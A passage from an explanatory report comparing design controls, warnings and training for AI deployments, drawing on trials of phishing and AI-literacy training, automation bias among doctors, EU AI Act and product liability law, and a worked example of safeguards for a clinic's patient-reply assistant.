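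The same trial supplied six of the 13 effects behind the median for behaviour. Robson and colleagues checked whether this mattered by counting only one effect per trial, and the evidence still counted as strong. A more serious weakness is that three of the six trials measured behaviour by questionnaire. People who had just learned the right way to sit at a desk, for example, could give the correct answer whether or not they sat that way.

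The result for health leaves open the possibility that training prevents some injuries, because injuries are rare, most trials followed workers for only about six months, and most courses consisted of a single session. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers keep training people without expecting large effects on health. Their advice is consistent with the later Campbell review, which found that measures aimed at individuals mostly had little or no effect on injuries.

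### Fake phishing emails at a hospital system

In a phishing email, an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get the recipient to reveal a password or open a malicious file. Phishing training is a useful comparison for AI training because in both cases staff have to spot an occasional convincing falsehood while busy with something else. Trials of phishing training have also been much larger than those of any AI course.

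*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, during 2023. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each employee a fake phishing email in each of eight months. Employees who clicked the link saw a training page if they were in one of four groups, or an error message if they were in the fifth, the control group.

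Trained groups clicked less often than the control group, but only by 1.7 percentage points. A simple average over the study's ten emails gives a click rate of 13.8% for the control group and 12.0% for the trained groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so the training had some effect, but it would barely hinder an attacker. Someone who emails 20 people and needs one click would succeed about 95% of the time against the control group (1 − 0.862^20) and 92% against the trained groups, assuming that people click independently.

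The content of the email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Without a control group, a hospital that sent its most convincing emails first could easily mistake the later drop in clicks for an effect of training.

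All employees also had to take an online security course every year, so Ho and colleagues compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it long ago. They found no significant difference in how often people clicked. A permanent benefit from the course would produce the same pattern, but that seems unlikely because in earlier studies, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within four to five months, and in one study within a month.

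Other randomised trials in real workplaces are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that people who saw training pages went on to click more often than people who didn't. A later, smaller trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small benefit, but Ho and colleagues point out that the trained employees did no better than others who only received an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. The training may have helped only by reminding employees that phishing exists.

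Laboratory studies had mostly found larger benefits, and Ho and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Laboratory volunteers may spend 15 minutes on the material because they came to take part in a study. At the hospital, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

All of these trials measured behaviour, such as clicks, rather than break-ins. Some people who clicked might have stopped when asked for their password, so the effect on break-ins could be larger or smaller than the effect on clicks.

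### Filters, login keys and reports from staff

HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the same hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. It estimates that even a filter that worked 99.9% of the time would let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails. If staff clicked on these as often as they did in the study, training would reduce clicks from about 2,060 a month to 1,810. Lowering the filter's miss rate from 0.1% to a little under 0.09% would achieve the same reduction.

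The study also contains an accidental test of filtering. The hospital had to exempt its fake emails from its own filter so that they would reach staff. In two of the months, someone set up the exemption incorrectly for one part of the control group, and the filter caught nearly all of the fake emails, so staff didn't have to recognise them. The emails came from a training company's standard templates, so a real attacker's emails would probably get past the filter more often.

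Ho and colleagues suggest that hospitals would get more for their money from technical measures such as hardware login keys. Each key is a small device that the employee registers with a website. At each login, the site sends a new challenge, the browser gives the device the page's address, and the device responds only if the address matches the one where it was registered. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets no usable response even if the employee is fooled. A code sent by text message lacks this protection, because the employee can type it into the fake page.

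Ho and colleagues did not test login keys, so the keys' effect can't be compared with the 1.7 points. The argument for the keys is based on how they work. They protect only logins, so they don't stop an attachment from installing malicious software, and they can be awkward to use. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* also recommends password managers that work only on the correct site. These are a little weaker because an impatient employee can usually copy the password out by hand.

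One behaviour-dependent control did look promising. Lain and colleagues found that a company can detect phishing effectively by collecting reports from its employees. Having many recipients helps the company as well as the attacker, because only one of them has to notice the phishing email and report it. If each of 100 recipients has a 5% chance of reporting an email, the chance that at least one will is over 99% (1 − 0.95^100). Someone then has to read the report and block the email before too many others click. A print shop with six employees benefits much less, but a large company might do better to teach staff to report suspicious AI answers than to hope each of them will catch every one.

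### Doctors who had learned about AI

Doctors are a good test of training because they already know a lot about the subject the AI advises them on. They are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

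*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

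Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger effect on those who read the flawed advice.

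The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training had any effect. The course prevented almost half of the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 25 points, and none of it if they would have lost 14. The trial does show that doctors remain vulnerable after a course much longer than most employers would pay for.

A more positive result has the same gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial in Pakistan, 58 AI-trained doctors completed a similar set of cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The abstract presents this as evidence of a "critical need for AI education", but everyone in the trial had received that education, so the trial measured the benefit of the model.

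The language model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it, so they had evidently left some good advice unused. Qazi and colleagues' doctors, by contrast, followed bad advice. A course that only made doctors more suspicious might lead them to follow less bad advice but also to ignore more good advice. Doctors need to be able to tell the two apart, and people don't seem to be very aware of whether they can. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and then a case to work through with a chatbot. Using the chatbot improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether their answers had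 improved.

In June 2026 Qazi and colleagues reported a trial that varied the interface instead of the advice. They gave 72 trained doctors AI assistance either with or without cues about its accuracy. The cues raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, a gain from interface design on top of training. The trial doesn't show that cues would help untrained doctors as much, since the course may have taught participants how to use them. It also doesn't show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, because the two trials had different participants and questions.

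Accuracy cues are also among the controls in the hierarchy that depend on behaviour. They are built into the system, but they protect the patient only if the doctor notices them and reconsiders. They are a better kind of warning, like the signals about particular answers that helped people more than a standing notice. A design control in the strict sense would be software that withholds any suggested dose above a fixed limit.

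### The missing comparison

To settle the matter, a trial would randomly assign doctors to four groups: no training or cues, training only, cues only, or both. Comparing the groups would show how well each measure works alone and whether they work better together. A fifth group could get a true design control, such as the dose check. The cases would need to include plenty of correct advice as well as errors, or a course that taught doctors to reject everything would look like a success. The trial should also retest everyone after six months, since training may fade and people may learn to ignore cues.

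No published trial seems to have done this, with doctors or anyone else. Researchers have mostly studied the two remedies separately, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) discusses tutorials for users and changes to the interface as separate branches of the field. The number of participants required is probably part of the reason. Assuming doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers need about 61 doctors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 7.6-point difference. To detect a difference half that size between cues and training, they need about 244 in each group, or nearly 1,000 in all.

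Some interface changes reduce overreliance on AI, meaning acceptance of its wrong output, but it would be rash to assume that they work better than training. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept the AI's answer, such as having to decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance but didn't end it, and they most helped people who already enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such steps with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans. A step focused on a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance without adding mental effort, but combining several steps may have been useless or even harmful.

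Other changes to the interface don't help. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested richer displays of advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Across all the displays, people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. The richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't make them better at telling when to follow it. So the claim that design beats training is too broad if design includes anything on a screen. The stronger evidence for design concerns measures that don't require people to judge anything, and neither of Qazi and colleagues' trials tested such a measure.

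### Why training fades, and what makes it work better

People forget training they don't use, and a rare hazard gives them little chance to use it. If the print shop's agent makes a serious mistake once every 20 working days, checking its emails feels like a waste of time on the other 19. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A new employee whose first month goes smoothly may learn more from that month than from the course.

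Skills may also fail to transfer from the classroom, where people know they are looking for errors, to work, where they are trying to answer a customer. Ho and colleagues found no sign that staff were tiring of the training pages, since completion rates were about the same for people who had seen one before. They think people instead treat security as secondary to whatever they are doing, which a better quiz won't change.

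People who remember their training perfectly may still not perform better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined teaching users which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong. An earlier study had found that such lessons didn't improve people's accuracy when they worked with a language model. Stringham and colleagues found that the lessons did help people predict when the model would fail. Both results can be true, because someone who knows that the model is bad at a certain kind of algebra may be bad at it too. The lesson is still useful if that person can ask a colleague instead.

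There is also a limit to what such training can teach. Stringham and colleagues searched 4,900 school mathematics problems for types that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such types for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. A user who had learned to recognise that one type would still have no warning of almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors. Courses about models' weak points will need rewriting with each new model, and they will become less useful if better models generally make fewer predictable mistakes.

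Training does work in some conditions. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 US government analysts which of 40 images were AI-generated. An expert then spent 30 minutes going through 57 examples, pointing out details such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and had the analysts try the method on new images. The analysts' accuracy, initially 72%, rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4) on another 40 images.

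Most of the improvement was in recognising real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. That is impressive because earlier courses had tended to make people distrust real images too. In one, people got nearly 20 points better at spotting fake faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. However, Kamali and colleagues trained every analyst, so some of the gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. They also tested the analysts straight after the session, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasted.

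Examples and practice seem to matter more than information. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual clues, without examples or feedback, produced no significant improvement. At the hospital, people who completed an interactive training page were later 19% less likely to click than people who saw one but didn't finish it, while completing a static page brought no such benefit. The people who finished may have been more careful to begin with, but then those who finished the static page should have done better too.

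Repetition probably also helps. One of the largest health effects in Robson and colleagues' review (d = 0.60) came from a German trial on preventing skin disease, in which student nurses had seven sessions over three years and the comparison group got a leaflet. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that even a two-hour workshop can change how schoolchildren use a chatbot, at least in the short term.

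The evidence for teaching people at the moment they make a mistake is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. Two of the hospital's four training pages discussed the email the employee had just clicked on, and the other two were general. The four groups' average click rates were within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Most people closed the page almost at once, so this is a fair test of showing such pages to busy staff, though a poor one of the content itself. The method also teaches only people who make the mistake. In a typical month, that was about a tenth of the hospital's employees, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

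For the print shop, this favours a short session with real examples over a long lecture. The owner could show staff 20 of the agent's replies, some of them wrong, have them decide which to send, and go through the answers straight away. The clearly wrong refund requests used to test the approval step could also serve as practice if the owner tells the approver the result each time. Repeating the exercise every few months, with errors the agent has made, would show whether the skill lasts. If staff still miss a third of the errors after several rounds, those results would give the owner reason to stop relying on them for that check.

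## Laws and standards that put design before information and training

European product-safety law has long required manufacturers to make a product safe by design before they rely on warnings. The EU's AI Act applies a similar order to some AI systems, although its wording is looser and these duties don't start until December 2027.

### Three steps in the AI Act

The Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a medical device safe. Most of these requirements fall on the "provider", roughly the developer. The print shop's email agent is not high-risk, but if the shop bought a program to rank job applicants, that program's developer would have to comply.

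Under Article 9, the developer must manage risks throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, lists what the developer must ensure when it chooses measures:

1. Design and development eliminate or reduce the risks "in as far as technically feasible".
2. Where appropriate, other measures mitigate and control the risks that the developer cannot eliminate.
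3. Deployers receive the required information and, where appropriate, training.

The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be acceptable.

EU rules for other products are firmer about the order. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which covers medical devices, has almost the same three steps, but manufacturers must follow them "in the following order of priority". ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, also ranks safe design first, protective measures second and information third. Its 2012 European edition included an annex under which manufacturers could not count information for users as a further reduction in risk, though later editions dropped this. The EU machinery regulation, as reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, requires manufacturers to apply its principles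 "in the order given", starting with eliminating hazards. The related standard, ISO 12100, follows the sequence of safe design, guards and information.

Article 9 contains no such phrase. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, concludes that the article doesn't prioritise measures at all. This seems too strong, because "where appropriate" qualifies mitigation and training but not design. Mitigation is also for risks that the developer cannot eliminate, so the developer has to consider elimination first. Still, a company's lawyers could fairly point out that legislators had the medical device wording available and didn't use it.

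*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control". According to VDE, the clause puts inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then user information and training. If the EU adopts the draft as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

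That could take some time. Public comment on the draft in Germany closed only on 11 November, according to the national standards body DIN (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems was out, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of a larger set. What the law means in practice will largely depend on these standards, so it also matters who can follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request that the Commission make the process more open.

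### What "technically feasible" and "acceptable" allow

Suppose the ranking program marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which disadvantages people who have taken parental leave. The developer could remove the gaps from the program's inputs and retest it, or leave the program unchanged and advise employers in the manual to look again at applicants with gaps. If the design change works, it is feasible, so a regulator could fault the developer for relying on the manual instead, however well written.

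The developer's best defence would be that the change doesn't work, because the program might infer the gaps from other dates on the CV or become less accurate for everyone. Article 9 lets the developer consider how its measures interact and balance them. It also covers only risks that the developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information.

Cost is a riskier defence, because the phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. The Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) compares that draft with the amendments that the Council and the European Parliament proposed. Parliament wanted an explicit test of reasonableness in this paragraph of the Act, but the final text doesn't contain one. Legal scholars disagree about whether a developer may still weigh costs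 against benefits.

Whether a developer must make a design change can depend on how the law treats cost. For example, a change might cost €200,000 and prevent an expected €50,000 of harm. A plain cost-benefit test would let the developer skip it. Under the stricter British test of "reasonably practicable", a cost four times the benefit might or might not excuse the developer. A "technically feasible" test, read literally, would require the change. Regulators may well read it less literally, but a developer would be unwise to rely on cost alone.

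The word "acceptable" gives the developer more freedom. Article 9 doesn't specify how much residual risk is acceptable, and the draft standard requires developers to set their own objective criteria, which could be lenient. But a developer with lenient criteria would still have to make feasible design changes, because Article 9 lists that duty separately from the requirement that the residual risk be acceptable.

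The draft standard also refers to the "state of the art", which it defines as generally accepted good practice, not experimental research. A developer wouldn't have to adopt a method that only a few researchers have tried. But if most ranking programs came to ignore employment gaps, a developer would find it hard to defend still relying on a paragraph in the manual.

A regulator would also have documents to examine. Developers must test high-risk systems before release, against measures set in advance, partly to identify the most suitable controls. They must also consider what knowledge and training they can expect of the deployer. Instructions that require a six-person print shop to run a statistical test for bias would therefore be a poor control, even if they were accurate. For a large company, fines for breaching these requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever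 is higher. A regulator could therefore probably penalise a developer for choosing a warning over a feasible design change, but only once the duties apply.

In the European Union, whether an AI system is legal can now depend on its technical safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act in July. Since 2 December, the amended Act has banned certain AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, and also systems that lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" and can foreseeably and repeatedly generate such material without major modification. The examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters and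 ways to report abuse, but not notices asking users to behave responsibly.

### Duties that rest on people

Other parts of the AI Act depend on what people do. Article 14, on human oversight, depends on both people and design. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article therefore requires some of what oversight needs, such as a stop button, but a person still has to notice when to press it. The omnibus didn't change the article's wording.

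It did weaken Article 4, on AI literacy. *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the legal definition as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The duty covers all deployers, including a print shop in the EU whose only AI system answers emails. A short practice session with real examples would probably satisfy it, whether or not the staff got better at spotting errors.

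California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, relies more heavily on information. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also show a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that suggests a break and repeats that the chatbot is not human. There is little evidence that such reminders protect people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

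Besides reminders, SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to take reasonable measures to stop them from showing sexually explicit images to minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

The table shows when these duties and Article 50 of the AI Act start to apply. Article 50 requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless this is obvious.

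| Duty | Main type of control | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | Training | February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
| Reminders for minors (SB 243) | Warning | January 2026 |
| Notice that a chatbot is AI (Article 50) | Warning | August 2026 |
| Safeguards against intimate deepfakes and child abuse material (Article 5) | Mostly engineering | 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management and oversight (Articles 9 and 14) for listed uses such as hiring | Design, then the rest | 2 December 2027 |
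| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Design, then the rest | 2 August 2028 |

With one exception, the duties to inform and train have started before the duties to design, mainly because a company can write a notice without waiting for a technical standard. Until the design duties start, a company can comply with every rule that applies to its hiring software without having considered a safer design. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reports the same December 2027 date for the duty of some deployers to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

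To avoid overlapping rules, the omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. A factory robot that uses AI will therefore come under the machinery regulation, which explicitly ranks safety measures. This could make it harder for the robot's manufacturer to justify a warning than it is for a developer of hiring software. Medical devices stay under the AI Act for now, although the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the list of product laws that determines this.

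### When a warning does not excuse a design

Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, while product liability law applies when an injured person claims compensation. US courts have long disagreed about the role of warnings in these cases. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes influential summaries of the law. Under the 1965 version, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when they did so was not defective. The 1998 version rejected this rule and treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. A warning that leaves a significant risk in place is not a substitute for a reasonable, safer design.

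The Texas Supreme Court applied the newer rule that same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the verdict against the manufacturer, because the jury had evidence of a safer design that competitors already used. The mechanic's failure to heed the label was a factor in the case but did not decide it. Other states have their own tests, so the Texas result is not a national rule.

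Courts must also decide whether chatbots are products at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's claims against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the notice was enough.

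The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, arguing among other things that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm automatically. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November, noting that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that its terms of use forbade using the service for self-harm. Under the 1998 approach, those facts matter, but they don't settle the main question of whether a safer design was reasonable. A court also has to consider the risks of the parents' proposal as well as its benefits, because ending a conversation might protect one person but leave another with nobody to talk to.

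The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software in its definition of a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Instructions and labels are relevant to whether a product is defective, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble isn't itself binding, but courts use it to interpret the rest of the directive.

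Injured people can also use Article 9 of the AI Act in claims under the directive. If they show that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system could therefore benefit from evidence that the developer skipped a feasible design change. This would not help a rejected job applicant, because the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to property and data, but not discrimination.

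### Workplace safety law

Employers can be subject to the hierarchy of controls even without a law specific to AI. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says existing law applies to AI. It expects employers to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and to reduce the risks, including those from cyberattacks, so far as is reasonably practicable.

British regulations from 1999 already put design before instruction. Employers should avoid risks where they can, combat the rest at source, and replace the dangerous with the less dangerous. Measures that protect everyone take priority over those that protect individuals, and giving employees instructions comes last. If the Health and Safety Executive prosecutes, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer that trained its staff instead of changing the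 AI system would therefore need to explain why.

HSE deals only with health and safety. Its remit covers operators getting hurt because the print shop uses AI to set the pace of the press and they try to keep up, but not the shop's agent deleting customers' files.

New South Wales in Australia went further in early 2026, when its parliament passed a law on "digital work systems", a term that covers algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety is not at risk when such a system allocates their work. They must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads or monitoring, unreasonable performance measures, or discrimination. Union officials investigating a suspected breach can ask to inspect the system.

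Since August 2025, the state's regulations have also required employers to apply the hierarchy of controls to psychological risks. Suppose scheduling software gives a press operator 12 jobs in a shift when eight is reasonable. The employer should first consider capping the number of jobs in the software. A course on coping with stress is much lower in the hierarchy, although it might be easier to arrange.

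### The case for flexible duties

Companies have good reasons to want some flexibility. A law that required a particular filter or type of sandbox could be out of date within a year. Even general design duties are hard to meet without standards that explain how to comply, and the European Union cited the lack of them as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It softened the literacy duty partly because strict obligations didn't suit every company and especially burdened small ones.

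Developers of general-purpose models also can't foresee every use. The developer of the print shop's model may not know that strangers will email the model, so it can't choose the shop's permissions. But it can tell the shop how often prompt injection succeeds against the model and which kinds of access are dangerous. Unlike a notice that asks customers to check their quotes, this information can make the shop safer without anyone having to remember it, because the shop can use it once to remove a permission. A duty to inform deployers can therefore lead to better design, as long as the deployer has the skill and authority to act on the information.

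A strict design duty could also deprive people of a useful product. On the day California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. His concern is reasonable, since no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. But it does not apply to Article 9, which requires only what is technically feasible rather than near-certainty.

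The argument for flexibility is therefore strong when a company is choosing between designs, but much weaker when it wants to offer a notice instead of any design change. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the EU's binding duties with the US preference for voluntary frameworks. These frameworks cost less to comply with, but they give a regulator little to enforce if a company picks a warning because it is easier. A modest compromise would be to let small companies choose their own controls but require a short written reason whenever they reject a safer design, which might take the print shop a page.

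## A worked example: choosing controls for an assistant that drafts replies to patients

To justify rejecting a safer design, a company has to estimate how much harm each option would prevent. In this example, patients at a group of clinics send questions through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. An AI assistant drafts a reply to each question, and a clinician sends, edits or discards the draft.

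The numbers in this example are invented. The assistant writes 10,000 drafts a month, and 200 of them contain a serious error, meaning one that could injure a patient who acted on it. Medication questions account for 2,500 of the drafts and 100 of the errors, an error rate of 4%, compared with 1.3% for the other drafts. Clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so 80 a month reach patients.

### Comparing the options

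The clinics are considering four changes. They could add a standing warning that drafts may be wrong, or train clinicians to find errors. They could install an interlock that holds back any medication draft whose drug or dose conflicts with the patient's record, so that a clinician has to write the reply. Or they could eliminate the assistant's use for medication questions.

| Option | Level | Errors in drafts | Share clinicians catch | Errors reaching patients |
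|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Standing warning | Administrative | 200 | 62% | 76 |
| Training | Administrative | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Interlock that stops 90% of medication errors | Engineering | 110 | 60% | 44 |
| No drafts for medication questions | Elimination | 100 | 60% | 40 |

The results follow the order of the hierarchy, but this depends on the inputs. The interlock and the exclusion do well because half of the serious errors concern medication. If that share were below about 28%, training would beat the interlock, and below 25% it would also beat the exclusion.

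The clinics therefore need to know what kinds of error their assistant makes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that used four faulty drafts. One had a typo in a drug's name, which a medication interlock might catch. Another gave outdated vaccine advice. The other two contained errors that a dose check would not catch: one missed signs of a blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

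The clinics could also substitute a better model, which would need to make 25% fewer serious errors to match training and 45% fewer to match the interlock. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients. Clinicians rated two models run by the hospital above the drafting tool from Epic, a supplier of medical records software. The models' advantage was largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness, so a higher-rated model wouldn't necessarily make 45% fewer serious errors.

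### When clinicians relax or patients go elsewhere

The totals in the table assume that nobody reacts to the new control. If the interlock makes clinicians trust the drafts more and their catch rate falls to 50%, 55 errors get through. If the catch rate falls below about 45% (1 − 60/110), the interlock does worse than training, and below about 27% it does worse than no change.

Biro and colleagues suspected something similar in their simulation, where most drafts were sound and 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI. But *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of an AI safety check in working clinics, suggests that a check can also make people more careful. In visits with more alerts, clinicians who could see them spent time responding and made fewer treatment errors. The alerts gave them a reason to look again, which a silent interlock doesn't. The clinics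 could at least avoid putting a "checked" label on drafts that pass.

Excluding medication questions may move the risk elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of them (500) go to a public chatbot that also makes serious errors 4% of the time. That adds 20 errors, with no clinician to catch them, and brings the total to 60, the same as with training. Exclusion leads to fewer serious errors than the interlock only if fewer than 4% of medication questions go to chatbots, because each 1% adds one error and exclusion starts with only four fewer.

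A public chatbot could well be worse than the clinics' assistant, since it can't see the patient's record. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports research by Doximity that found that general-purpose models made many dosing errors. Doximity sells a competing tool, so its findings warrant some caution. If the public chatbot's error rate were 8%, the exclusion would leave 80 errors, no better than doing nothing.

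The figure of 40 also assumes that clinicians make no serious errors when they answer medication questions themselves. With the assistant, 40 errors in 2,500 reviewed replies reach patients, a rate of 1.6%, so the exclusion helps only if clinicians' unaided error rate is lower. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real medication questions, but both sets of answers contained errors. ChatGPT's answers were also unreviewed, which made them easier to outperform than reviewed replies would be.

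### Controls that remove the same errors

Installing both of the best controls would prevent no more errors than the exclusion alone. The exclusion prevents 40 of the original 80 errors and the interlock prevents 36, but the two figures can't be added because the interlock would have nothing to check once the assistant stopped drafting replies about medication. The interlock would be useful again if the clinics excluded only the riskiest drugs.

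Training combines better with either control because it applies to every kind of error. It would bring the total down to 33 with the interlock (110 × 0.3) or 30 with the exclusion. In either case, training would prevent about 10 errors rather than 20, because there are fewer left to catch.

The interlock may also overlap with the clinicians' review. The total of 44 assumes that clinicians catch 60% of the medication errors that get past the interlock. If both catch mainly obvious mistakes, clinicians could also miss all ten that get past the interlock, and the total would be 50. If a weaker interlock stopped only the 60 medication errors that clinicians already catch, 80 errors would still reach patients, as they would without it.

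*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,570 messages at Stanford's health system, contains a hint of this pattern. An automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Obvious faults, such as another patient's data, were less common in the used drafts, but failures to recommend urgent care were slightly more common. The used drafts contained only 36 errors in total, so the difference in urgent-care failures could easily be chance.

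If it is real, the clinics might gain more from a rule aimed at what clinicians tend to overlook. For example, software could send any message that mentions a swollen leg straight to a nurse.

### Using measured rates

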